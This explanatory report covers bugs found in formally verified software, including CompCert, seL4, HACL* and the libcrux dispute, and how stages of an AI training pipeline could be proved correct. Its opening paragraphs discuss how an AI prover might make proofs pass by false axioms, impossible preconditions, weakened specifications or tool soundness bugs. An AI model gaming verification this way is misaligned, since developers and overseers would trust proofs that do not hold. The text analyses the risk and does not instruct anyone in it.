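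Some of these tricks are easier to catch than others. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can find a false one even when the proof is long. An impossible condition on a function's inputs is exposed as soon as verified code calls the function, because the caller has to prove that the condition holds. HACL* is often called from ordinary C, which would not expose the condition this way.

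A weaker specification is the hardest to police because honest engineers also change specifications. While proving the C code correct, the seL4 team made 34 changes to the specifications to record real limits of the implementation, such as the largest identifier for an address space. Beckert and colleagues limited the length of the arrays their sorter accepts. Adding `hi <= 1000` to the midpoint function is the same kind of edit, and would be reasonable in a program that never searches more than a thousand items. Only someone who knows what the program is for can tell whether the limit is acceptable.

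An AI prover may also be more likely than a person to exploit a soundness bug. Ahman and colleagues argue that such bugs in F* are less worrying than they sound, because most appear only in strange programs that a typical user would rarely write. But a system that tries thousands of variations until one passes could find such a program by accident.

### Does the cost move to the specification?

The abstract specification of seL4 took four person-months to write, less than 2% of the total effort, but the first version had many mistakes. During the first refinement proof, the team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable one. About half of these changes concerned bugs in the algorithms or the design, such as a missing check on a user's input.

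The proof engineers found these problems because they had to understand why a proof was failing, so part of the eight person-years in that row of the table went into working out what the kernel should do. An AI prover could find the same mismatches between code and specification much faster, but someone would still have to decide which of the two to correct in each case. That person would not have learned the system by proving things about it.

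Reading would also become a larger share of the work. If specifications grow in proportion to code, a system of 100,000 lines would have an abstract specification of roughly 60,000 lines. Few people could read that and notice what was missing. Klein and colleagues recommend proving shorter, more general properties of a long specification, as they did with integrity for seL4. If proofs took less effort, this would be more practical, since a team could ask for proofs of dozens of such properties and read only the statements of the properties. The team could still miss a mistake that violated none of them.

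EverParse generates proofs automatically, so it gives some idea of what work remains when proofs take almost no human effort. The engineers still had to work out what the old Windows parsers accepted, and a faster prover would not have done that.

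## Which bugs did verified software still have?

Errors in verified software have come from wrong specifications, unproved code around the proof, proof tools and hardware. Most of the known cases came from unproved code.

### Unproved code around the proof

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside GCC, LLVM and other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that have only one correct result. If two compilers turn the same program into executables that print different results, at least one compiler is wrong. CompCert 1.6 failed on this function:

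`int bar(unsigned x) { return -1 <= (1 && x); }`

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1, and −1 is less than both, so the function should always return 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared the two numbers as unsigned 32-bit integers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. This bug and five similar ones were in CompCert's front end, where the handling of C's automatic conversions between number types had not yet been proved correct. The developers later extended the proof to cover these conversions.

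KaRaMeL, the unverified compiler that translates HACL* into C, had a bug involving the same part of the language. It is one of six KaRaMeL bugs that Ahman and colleagues describe, and it concerns the calculation (255 + 1)/2 on 8-bit numbers. In F*, 255 + 1 wraps round to 0, and half of 0 is 0. C converts 8-bit numbers to a larger type before adding them, so the sum is 256 and the answer is 128. The C program therefore returns the wrong answer unless KaRaMeL inserts a conversion back to 8 bits after the addition.

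HACL* also relies on about 1,800 lines of unverified C that adapt the library to different platforms. This code is a small fraction of the library, but Bhargavan writes that bugs turned up there more often than in the specifications. A typical example is code that handles *endianness*, the order in which a processor stores the bytes of a number. Users found these bugs on platforms that the project's automated tests didn't cover.

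Programs that use networks and disks need more unproved code than a compiler does. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that coordinate data across several computers and found 16 bugs: 11 in the code that connects the verified part to the operating system, three in specifications and two in verification tools. The proof of one system, Chapar, assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the unproved code sent messages in a way that allowed duplicates, which could make the stored data inconsistent.

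seL4 has had similar trouble in configurations without a proof. The release notes for seL4 13.0.0 (2024) describe a bug in multicore Arm systems that run virtual machines. A program with access to a particular kind of kernel object could make the kernel follow a null pointer, which crashed the whole system. The functional correctness proof rules out this kind of crash, but only on the single-core configurations it covers.

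### Wrong specifications and models

CompCert's definition of the PowerPC processor once allowed an instruction that reserves stack space to contain a number of any size. The real instruction stores this number in 16 bits, so the number can't be lower than −32,768. Yang and colleagues found programs for which CompCert generated the instruction with −44,432. The proof was valid for the processor as CompCert defined it. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty executable resulted.

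A more serious case came to light when researchers tried to extend CompCert's proof to programs that consist of several files. Usually a compiler translates each file separately and a linker joins the results. The researchers found that CompCert 2.4 could miscompile a program of this form:

```
// a.c
#include <stdio.h>
int count;
extern int* const p;

int main() {
    count = 1;
    *p = 0;
    printf("%d\n", count + count);
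}

// b.c
extern int count;
int* const p = &count;
```

The second file makes `p` point to `count`. The first file sets `count` to 1 and then writes 0 to wherever `p` points, so `count` becomes 0. The program should therefore print 0, but the version compiled by CompCert printed 2.

CompCert compiles a.c without access to b.c, so it has to allow for `p` pointing to `count`. Its analysis of read-only data wrongly ruled this out, so the compiler assumed that `count` was still 1 and calculated 1 + 1. CompCert's theorem was still true, because at that time it covered only programs compiled as a single unit. But most C programs have more than one file, so the theorem didn't cover how people used the compiler.

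The same researchers found a false axiom in the proof. CompCert uses helper functions for some operations on 64-bit integers and looks them up by name. The axiom was that the functions it found always behaved correctly. But if a program defined its own `__i64_dtos` function that always returned 3, CompCert used that function to convert 5.0 to an integer, and the result was 3 instead of 5. The C standard reserves names that begin with two underscores for compilers and libraries, so a normal program was unlikely to trigger the bug. The developers patched both problems.

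Bhargavan reports that HACL*'s developers also found mistakes in its mathematical specifications, twice in nine years of use, and had to change the code and proofs. Until then, the proofs had shown that the code matched the wrong specifications. Tests against published examples or other people's implementations can catch such mistakes, because they don't depend on the specification that the proof uses.

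### Bugs in proof tools

Monniaux and Boulmé quote a figure of about one critical bug found in Rocq each year. One bug, which affected types with more than 255 constructors (the forms a value of the type can take), allowed a user to prove a false statement. Such bugs often occur in the machinery that Rocq uses to evaluate programs quickly during a proof, and CompCert uses that machinery directly in only a few places.

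Rocq also lets users switch off some of its safety checks. Normally, it accepts a recursive function only if it can verify that the function will finish. Without this check, a user could define a function that is supposed to return a proof of any statement but only calls itself, and then use it to "prove" that false is true. A separate checker lists every place where a developer has switched the check off, and Monniaux and Boulmé report that there are none in CompCert.

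Ahman and colleagues count 26 soundness bugs in F*. This is a reason for caution, but the count doesn't measure how many false theorems people have relied on. A soundness bug does harm only if a developer writes wrong code and the proof of that code also triggers the bug. Monniaux and Boulmé point out that in CompCert, the mistake in the code would also have to look correct to anyone reading the source and affect too few programs for testing to catch it.

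### Hardware that breaks the model

On some Arm processors, seL4 didn't handle the caches as its proofs assume, according to the release notes for version 13.0.0. The kernel overwrites memory with zeros before giving it to another program. On the affected processors, the zeros could remain in a cache without reaching main memory. A program that bypassed the cache could then read what the previous program had stored in main memory. seL4's confidentiality theorem excludes this kind of leak, but the formal model has no caches, so the proof couldn't reveal it.

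Sometimes the fault lies in the processor. Operating systems rely on the processor to stop ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory. In January 2018, researchers published Meltdown, an attack that broke this protection on many Intel processors. These processors start some instructions early and then abandon them, but the abandoned instructions can leave traces in the cache, which Meltdown used to read the kernel's memory. seL4's developers responded with an option that hides most of the kernel's memory from the processor while a user program runs. Meltdown didn't contradict a theorem, because seL4 has no confidentiality proof for x86, but such a proof would have assumed that the processor enforced its memory protection.

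### The libcrux dispute

In 2026, a public argument about the cryptographic library libcrux produced unusually detailed examples of errors in both verified and unverified code. Both sides had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cryspen developed the library and promotes its verification tools and services. Its critic, Nadim Kobeissi, runs Symbolic Software, which sells security audits and in May announced a competitor to hpke-rs, one of the Cryspen libraries he had criticised. Some later documents name CE Labs as the developer of libcrux, but CE Labs was spun off from Cryspen only on June 25, after most of the dispute (*Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

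The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported the first bug in November 2025, before Kobeissi got involved. He found that libcrux produced different keys from the same starting value on two Arm computers. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) attributes the bug to an unverified substitute that libcrux used on Arm processors without special instructions for the hash function SHA-3. The substitute passed the wrong arguments. Bhargavan, Cryspen's co-founder, writes that he introduced the bug and that the machines he tested on never ran that code.

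*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents this bug and twelve others in libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine of the thirteen are in unverified code and four are in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi calls all of them vulnerabilities, although attackers can't exploit the last four directly because specifications and proofs don't run.

### A counter that wraps round

The most serious of the nine bugs in unverified code affected hpke-rs, a library that encrypts messages to a recipient's public key. It can encrypt many messages with one key, as long as each message has a different number, called a *nonce*, which the library derives from a counter.

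To see why the nonce must not repeat, consider an encryption method that turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits. It combines these with the message using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. Suppose two four-bit messages use the same nonce and therefore the same stream:

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 0110 | 0011 |
| Stream | 1010 | 1010 |
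| Encrypted message | 1100 | 1001 |

An eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted messages to get 0101, which is also the XOR of the original messages because the secret stream cancels out. Anyone who knows or guesses one message can then work out the other. With some encryption methods, a repeated nonce also lets the attacker forge messages.

The counter in hpke-rs had 32 bits, so it returned to 0 after 4,294,967,296 messages. A server that encrypted a million messages a second would reach that point in about 72 minutes. The code had an overflow check, but it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach. Test builds would have stopped with an error, but in the release builds that people use, the counter returned to 0 without warning.

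RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an entry in a database of security flaws in Rust software, confirms the bug and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Few programs would have been at risk, because reaching the limit took billions of messages in one session. The repaired version uses a 64-bit counter, which would take more than 500,000 years to overflow at a million messages a second, and reports an error if it does.

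Another of the nine bugs disabled a security check in ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. A program verifying a signature must reject it if certain numbers are too large. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), in one version of the algorithm those numbers can be at most 131,072, and only values below 130,994 are allowed. Because of a doubled constant, libcrux compared them with 262,066 instead, so the check could never reject a signature. A dishonest signer could create signatures that libcrux accepted and other programs rejected.

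### A wrong constant in a specification

The clearest of the four errors in specifications and proofs concerns ML-KEM, an algorithm that lets two computers agree on a secret key. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and compresses each one to a small number of bits, d, to save space. Compression multiplies the number by 2ᵈ, divides by 3,329 and rounds. Decompression multiplies the compressed number by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds.

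A program can round to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor and then rounding down. When compressing, it should add 1,664, which is half of 3,329 without the fraction. When decompressing, it should add half of 2ᵈ. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that the specification of decompression used 1,664 as well. With one-bit numbers, where 2ᵈ is 2, the difference is large:

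| Compressed number | Correct result | Specification's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0 + 1)/2, rounded down to 0 | (0 + 1,664)/2 = 832 |
| 1 | (3,329 + 1)/2 = 1,665 | (3,329 + 1,664)/2, rounded down to 2,496 |

Symbolic slightly exaggerates when it claims that the specification is wrong for every input at all the sizes ML-KEM uses. With 11-bit numbers, the specification turns 0 into 1,664/2,048, which correctly rounds down to 0. But the specification is wrong often enough that no one could prove the library's code correct against it, because the code uses the right formula.

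An attempted proof should therefore have failed and exposed the error, but nobody ran one. F* lets developers *admit* a claim, which makes F* accept it without a proof. The libcrux build admitted the module meant to connect the code to the specification, yet the library's documentation listed that module as verified for correctness.

The other three errors were similar slips:

- **Missing conversion:** The specification of ML-KEM encryption added numbers in two different representations without converting them first.
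- **Wrong bound:** A lemma stated that a function which reads 12-bit numbers produces only numbers that fit in one bit.
- **Wrong multiplication:** A definition that the ML-DSA proofs relied on multiplied x by x instead of x by y.

The wrong bound stayed in the code because the build skipped slow proofs by default. Symbolic found no automated check in the project that enabled them. The lemma was added in a change meant to replace admitted claims with real proofs.

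Kobeissi argues that the multiplication error makes the related ML-DSA proofs unsound, but its effect is harder to judge. By Symbolic's own account, F* hid the faulty definition from Z3, which instead used unproved axioms that described ordinary multiplication. The definition contradicts the axioms, which is a flaw in the proof. However, a proof that used only the axioms might still be valid after the definition is corrected.

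### Cryspen's reply and the fixes

Bhargavan replied to the first reports on February 12, before Symbolic had published the specification errors. He wrote that the recent bugs were in unverified code, that libcrux's guarantees apply only to its verified modules, and that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. Symbolic replied by citing the decompression error and two of the others.

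Whether this refutes Bhargavan depends on what counts as verified code. None of the four errors made the library calculate a wrong result, so his statement is correct if "code" means the program that runs. But users who read that a module is verified will assume that a computer has checked its proof, and the build had skipped that check for these ML-KEM modules. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification of all the code before entering the library, which is hard to reconcile with Symbolic's description of the build.

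Cryspen's documentation introduces its *libcrux* library as "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". Cryspen then says there that the library is still in pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to contact the maintainers. A reader who saw only the title would get the wrong impression of the library's maturity and of how much of it had proofs.

The companies also argued about how to disclose the bugs. Kobeissi had submitted fixes for four of them in early February. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen closed his submissions, blocked his account and then applied the same changes without crediting him. Cryspen had objected that Symbolic's disclosures were irresponsible and put users at risk. GitHub's February 13 advisory, *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026), lists the nonce repair only as a fix for a "potential overflow in context counter". Users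 might not have realised from this how urgent the update was.

Cryspen fixed the ML-DSA signature check on March 4 and credited the bug's discoverer. Later that month, it submitted its own security advisories to RustSec, according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that strongly supports Kobeissi. The post quotes Bhargavan telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

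### How Amazon handles the same problem

Kobeissi compares libcrux with AWS-LC, Amazon's partly verified cryptographic library. He finds that both projects have the same types of failure at the verification boundary, but that their developers handle them very differently. He looks at whether the developers document what they have proved, run the proofs automatically and describe the limits clearly.

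Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) reports that no change can enter AWS-LC until all the proofs pass, and that running them takes about 30 minutes. By the company's count, about 16 of 616 proposed changes in 2023 included fixes to keep the proofs working. Running the proofs on every change would have exposed the false one-bit lemma as soon as somebody added it, provided the automated run included the relevant proof.

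The engineers also make different claims about different kinds of code. Amazon Web Services (2026) describes the proofs for two libraries that implement ML-KEM and ML-DSA:

| | Properties proved | ML-KEM proofs | ML-DSA proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C code | No memory or type errors | 191 | 193 |
| Assembly code | Correct results, no memory errors, secret-independent timing | 36 | 27 |

The proofs for the C code don't show that it calculates the right answer, so in that respect they are weaker than what Cryspen aims for in libcrux. But a developer can tell from the table which properties still depend on testing. The number of proofs is a poor measure of quality, since one proof may cover a short helper function and another an entire algorithm. Amazon, like Cryspen, is describing its own product.

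### What the proofs prevented

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. In most compilers, many of the errors were in the optimisation passes. The researchers found no such errors in CompCert's verified passes, even after about six CPU-years of searching. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in the study in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors.

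Later tests gave similar results. CompCert 2.0 compiled a million random programs without a detectable error. Version 2.1 did the same with another million while using *inlining*, an optimisation that replaces a function call with a copy of the function's code. GCC showed one error in these tests and Clang showed none, but only because the testers had switched off their optimisations. CompCert's advantage is that it can optimise a program without the errors that optimisation usually brings. Random programs don't resemble the ones people write, so these tests can't show how often an ordinary programmer would notice the difference.

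Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves, the rules that the computers follow to keep their data consistent. Such mistakes are common even in mature unverified distributed systems. But the three verified systems were research prototypes, with far fewer users to discover problems than a commercial database would have.

The seL4 developers could compare testing with proof on the same code. Klein and colleagues report that testing and use had uncovered 16 bugs in the C code before verification began, and that the proof exposed another 144. The comparison favours proof somewhat, because the team knew verification was coming and had less reason to test exhaustively. More testing would probably have found some of the 144, but nobody would have known how many remained.

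According to Bhargavan, most bugs in cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL are memory errors, arithmetic mistakes or timing leaks. Proofs in F* can rule out the first two kinds, provided the specification is right. He reports that the large verified components he has worked on have had no bugs apart from the two wrong specifications in HACL*. He has an interest in that conclusion, but Kobeissi's audit offers some support for it. Kobeissi had a strong incentive to find a wrong result from a verified part of libcrux, but the errors he found there were in the specifications and proofs.

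Other tests also suggest that libcrux's ML-KEM code works. When Symbolic Software (2026) ran its own tests on version 0.0.8, the library passed 54, failed none and skipped 24. The blog post *cross checking post quantum kem part 2* (2026) reports that libcrux and two independently written libraries produced identical output from the same inputs. Proof doesn't fully explain these results, because the decompression code was correct even though F* had never checked it against the specification.

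## Which parts of a training pipeline could be proved correct?

The developers of HACL* could prove their code correct because cryptographic algorithms have published standards. For a training pipeline, the nearest equivalent is the paper that describes the method, and papers often leave details for the programmer to settle. Still, every stage of a pipeline does a job that somebody could specify:

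| Stage | What a specification could require |
|---|---|
| Data and masks | The prediction at each position in a text doesn't depend on later words |
| Loss and reward | The code computes the intended formula |
| Differentiation | The computed gradient is the true derivative of the loss |
| Optimiser | Each update to the parameters follows the published rule |
| Distribution | Thousands of chips together compute what a single chip would |
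| Compilers and kernels | The machine code computes what the program describes |

A *loss* is a score that training is meant to lower, and a *reward* is one it is meant to raise. A *kernel* here is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices, not the core of an operating system.

### Data and masks

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text. The network processes all positions at once, so a *mask* must hide the later words from each position, or the network could copy the answer. The mask has a short specification: if two texts agree up to position i, the network's predictions at position i are the same for both. This is a form of noninterference, with the later words as the secret.

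Other masks deal with padding. The texts in a batch have different lengths, so the pipeline fills up the short ones with meaningless symbols that shouldn't affect the loss. Suppose one text has three words with a loss of 2 each, and another has one word with a loss of 6 and two symbols of padding. The "average loss" could be any of these:

- **Over the real words:** (2 + 2 + 2 + 6)/4 = 3.
- **Over all six positions, counting padding as zero:** 12/6 = 2.
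- **Over each text, then over the two texts:** (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

All three versions run without an error message. If a paper mentions only minimising the average loss, that description could fit any of them, so somebody has to choose one before a proof can start.

*TorchLean* (2026) warns that a proof about a network with the wrong mask or padding is still valid, "but not for the intended computation". It lets programmers write a network, along with its data loader, loss, optimiser and training loop, in the proof assistant Lean. The style is familiar to users of PyTorch, a popular framework for building and training networks. For supported programs, TorchLean produces a graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses that same graph to run the network, differentiate it and prove things about it. This prevents a mismatch between the network that runs and the network in the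 proof. The shared graph doesn't guarantee that its mask is the one the developer wanted, and an optimiser written in Lean still has to be proved correct.

### A reward with the wrong sign

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues trained language models to write text that people preferred, such as continuations with a positive tone. Their reward had two parts. One part, r, estimated how much people would like the text. The other, called the KL penalty, grew as the model drifted away from its original version, which kept the text readable. In simplified form,

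R = r − βk

where k measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The model therefore optimised for negative sentiment while its text stayed natural. The table shows one arrangement of signs that would have this effect, with invented scores and β = 0.1:

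| Text | r | k | Correct: r − βk | Whole reward flipped: −r + βk | Penalty's sign flipped too: −r − βk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful sentence | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | −2.1 |
| Hostile sentence | −2 | 1 | −2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 50 | −5 | 5 | −5 |

Training favours the outputs with the highest score. If a bug flips one sign in the score's calculation, gibberish scores highest and somebody soon notices, but if it flips two, the model learns to write fluent, hostile sentences.

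Either of these specifications would have exposed the bug:

- For all r and k, the new code returns the same reward as the old code.
- If k stays the same and r rises, the reward rises.

The first suits any reorganisation of code meant to preserve its behaviour. An SMT solver would quickly find a counterexample, such as r = 1 and k = 0, where the old code returns 1 and the new code returns −1. A similar property for the penalty, that more drift lowers the reward, would have missed the bug because it holds in both the last column and the correct one.

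A single test with r = 1 and k = 0 would also have caught this error, so most of the benefit comes from writing the property down. Proof becomes more useful when the sign can go wrong in several places. The pipeline might record people's choices in the wrong order, or the optimiser might lower the reward instead of raising it, and a proof about the formula for R would cover neither. A better specification would cover the whole pipeline. It would require that if people prefer answer A to answer B, a sufficiently small update based on that comparison raises A's score relative to B's.

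### Proving a gradient correct

Improving a network requires the *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. *Backpropagation* computes it by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. A wrong gradient can slow or stall training, but developers tend to suspect noisy data or a badly chosen model first, since these can have the same effect. Selsam, Liang and Dill therefore built Certigrad. Their paper, *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), describes it as the first use of machine-checked proof to develop a machine learning system.

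They illustrate the method with the function softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove this in Lean. After applying the rules of calculus, Lean is left with the claim

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

which is false in general, so the proof fails. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. A test at x = 0 would have missed the mistake, because both sides are ½ there. At x = 2 they are about 0.12 and 0.88.

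Hand-derived formulas are another source of errors. Selsam and colleagues discuss a formula for the average of a logarithm under a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For a single variable, the correct result is −½(σ² + μ² + log 2π), but the hypothetical programmer in their example writes −μ² instead of μ². If μ = 2 and σ = 1, the correct value is −3.42, while the wrong formula gives 0.58. Certigrad includes a proof of a closely related simplification, so users don't have to repeat the algebra.

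Certigrad handles networks that draw random numbers as they run. The gradient from a single run is then random too, so its main theorem is about averages:

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇θ E[cost(g, X)]

Here g is the network, θ its parameters, X the values computed in a run, bprop the gradient that the program returns, and E the average over the random draws. The theorem guarantees that the program's gradient is right on average. Checking this empirically would take many runs and a statistical test.

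Selsam and colleagues first proved a slow, simple version correct and then proved that a faster one was equivalent to it. The code for the speedup was short, but the proof exposed two errors in it. The work also revealed conditions missing from the specification, such as the requirement that certain functions be differentiable for all random draws. Certigrad's developers wrote a program that tries to prove these conditions for each model.

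To save time, they started with axioms about integrals that were false because they left out some necessary conditions. They later repaired the axioms, which added two conditions to the theorem but required no changes to the code. They argue that an honest developer is extremely unlikely to exploit such an axiom by accident, though an AI prover might.

The team trained a small network on images of handwritten digits, using two processor cores. The loss fell as fast as in TensorFlow, a standard framework, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. But the proof covers only part of the running program. It covers the gradient but not the optimiser that uses it, or Eigen, the separate library that multiplied the matrices. It also assumes numbers of unlimited precision.

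### Updates and random noise

The optimiser uses the gradient to change the parameters. The simplest rule is θ′ = θ − ηg, where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the step size. Adam, which Certigrad's developers used in their experiment, also keeps running averages of the gradient and its square. These rules are only a few lines long, so proving that code follows them should be much easier than proving a compiler correct. Such a proof would show that each update follows the published rule, but not that thousands of updates lead to a good network.

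Some pipelines add random noise to the gradients to protect the people whose data they use. *Differential privacy* makes this protection precise. In its strictest form, a program M must satisfy the following for every set S of possible results and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person can make a result at most about 11% more likely.

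Differential privacy depends on adding noise with the right probability distribution, which testing can't establish. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a set of Lean proofs that two random-number programs draw from exactly the distributions they should. SampCert also includes theorems that bound the total loss of privacy when a program combines several private steps. Its developers could optimise the code aggressively because a mistake would make the proof fail, and the result ran faster than an earlier unverified implementation of one of the algorithms. The programs return whole numbers, so they avoid the rounding problems that affect most of a training pipeline. A proof of private training would also have to cover the code that limits each person's influence on the gradient.

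### Why rounding makes proofs harder

Chips store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format has 24 binary digits, roughly seven decimal ones. Near 10⁸, it can represent only multiples of 8, so 10⁸ + 1 gets rounded to 10⁸. As a result,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

Regrouping the terms of a sum can change the result in a chip's floating-point arithmetic, though it wouldn't in ordinary algebra. Compilers and distributed systems routinely regroup terms to save work.

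One solution is a specification that fixes the order of operations, so that only one answer is correct. The drawback is that every faster arrangement then counts as an error. The other solution is to accept any answer within a proved error bound. For a sum of n numbers in any order, a standard bound is approximately

error ≤ (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the three numbers above, this bound allows an error of about 24, so both 0 and 1 are acceptable. But a program that forgot to add the 1 would also return 0, so it would pass. The bound is much more useful when the numbers don't cancel. For a thousand positive numbers, it limits the error to about 0.006% of the total.

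Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that switching to floating-point numbers technically invalidates their specification, but they add that rounding errors are well understood and that proofs could in principle rule them out, since other researchers have verified floating-point programs. Bounding the rounding error would be much harder for a whole training run than for a single sum, because each step starts from the rounded result of the previous one. After enough steps, a worst-case bound could be so wide that it excluded almost nothing.

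Rounding can even cancel an update. Suppose a parameter is 1 and every update subtracts 0.001. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the next number below 1 is about 0.996, so 0.999 rounds back to 1. After a thousand updates, the parameter should be 0 according to a proof about real numbers, but it is still 1 in the program. Pipelines commonly avoid this by also keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters.

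Training is *deterministic* if the same code, data and starting point always produce bit-for-bit identical parameters. This makes faults easier to reproduce and would let an auditor repeat a run. PyTorch can restrict a program to operations that give the same result every time, which usually slows it down, but results may still differ on other types of chip or other versions of the software. Small differences are normal in large runs. *TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) attributes them to changes in the order of operations, and notes that low-precision formats and the use of different kernels for the same operation make them worse. A deterministic pipeline can still be incorrect, since one with a flipped reward can produce the same bad network every time.

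### Splitting the work among thousands of chips

The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers divide the data, layers and individual matrices among thousands of them. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs specific to this division in the training systems Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and nnScaler. Such bugs are often silent. Developers and users needed months of discussion to identify one mistake in how Megatron-LM scaled the loss. Testing is difficult because normal rounding differences can hide an error, and because nobody can run the full model on a single chip for comparison.

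Lu and colleagues say that verifying all the software involved would be impractical, partly because much of it depends on chip makers' closed code. Their tool, TrainVerify, instead checks the *execution plan* for a particular training run, which is another use of translation validation. The plan is a graph of all the calculations and messages in one training step.

A small example shows what the tool looks for. Suppose the network has to multiply two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results:

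(1, 2, 3, 4) · (5, 6, 7, 8) = 5 + 12 + 21 + 32 = 70

Chip 1 handles the first two entries and gets 17, and chip 2 handles the rest and gets 53. The chips then exchange their results and add them to get 70. If the plan leaves out the exchange, chip 1 carries on with 17 and chip 2 with 53. TrainVerify replaces the numbers with symbols and uses the SMT solver Z3 to establish that

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄)

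whatever the values are. Without the exchange, no such equation holds, and the tool returns a counterexample. It can also detect a plan that adds up results from the wrong chips, such as chips that are working on a different batch of text.

Real plans involve billions of numbers, too many for a solver. TrainVerify therefore cuts the plan into stages, proves each stage separately, and shrinks the matrices. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula, so a tiny matrix can replace a huge one as long as it still uses every part of the formula. The lists above could shrink to two entries but not to one, because then there would be nothing to add and the solver would not detect the missing exchange. Lu and colleagues give a mathematical proof that the result for the small matrices extends to the full ones.

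On one server with 32 processor cores, the checks took between 12 minutes and 9 hours:

| Model | Chips in the plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 8,192 | 8 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | 2,048 | 9 hours |

Training at this scale takes weeks or months, so the delay is minor. Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 real bugs from the three systems, and TrainVerify caught each of them in under a minute. They chose bugs of the kinds the tool targets, so this result doesn't show what share of all training bugs it would catch. The tool also found unknown faults in nnScaler, which is more impressive. In one, the plan divided a text among several chips but didn't divide the list of position numbers to match, so each chip treated its part as the beginning of the text.

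TrainVerify still leaves a lot unverified. Users must trust Z3, the tool's own 6,000 lines of Python, the kernels, and the libraries that carry messages between chips. The tool treats values as real numbers, so it ignores rounding, and it reduces the optimiser to a simple local update. It doesn't cover errors in how programs manage stored values, such as updating only the 16-bit copy of the parameters. Developers sometimes accept an approximation that uses fewer resources when they divide a model, and the tool can then check the exact version instead of the one that will run.

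The single-chip version of the model is the specification, and nnScaler produces that version too. If nnScaler misread the original code, the mistake could appear in both versions and the check would pass. A flipped reward would also pass, since both versions would contain it.

Other tools compare two graphs by rewriting them with rules that preserve their meaning, such as (AB)ᵀ = BᵀAᵀ for matrices, until the graphs match. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) names Aerify, Entangle and Scalify as examples. Its own method compares implementations of the same model in different frameworks, and searches for the rules it needs during the check. A false rule could make the method accept two implementations that aren't equivalent.

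### A compiler fault at Anthropic

Compilers and kernels then have to carry out the plan. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault at this level in unusual detail. Claude models write text by calculating a probability for every possible next word and choosing at random among the most likely. On Google's TPU chips, the software sometimes excluded the most likely word from that choice.

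The first of the two causes was a difference in precision. The models calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler, XLA, could convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.4001 and 0.4004. In bfloat16 these round to the same number and the words tie, but in 32 bits the second is ahead. Two parts of the program could then pick different words as the most likely, and the program could drop the most likely word from the candidates. Anthropic's engineers added a workaround in December 2024.

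In August 2025, the engineers fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had been hiding the second cause. The program used an approximate method to find the most likely words quickly, and this method could return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and configurations. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's evaluations missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, thinks it may have affected two other models, and has since switched to an exact method.

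This happened while the models were serving users. But many pipelines also generate text during training and reward the best of it, so a similar fault there could change what a model learns.

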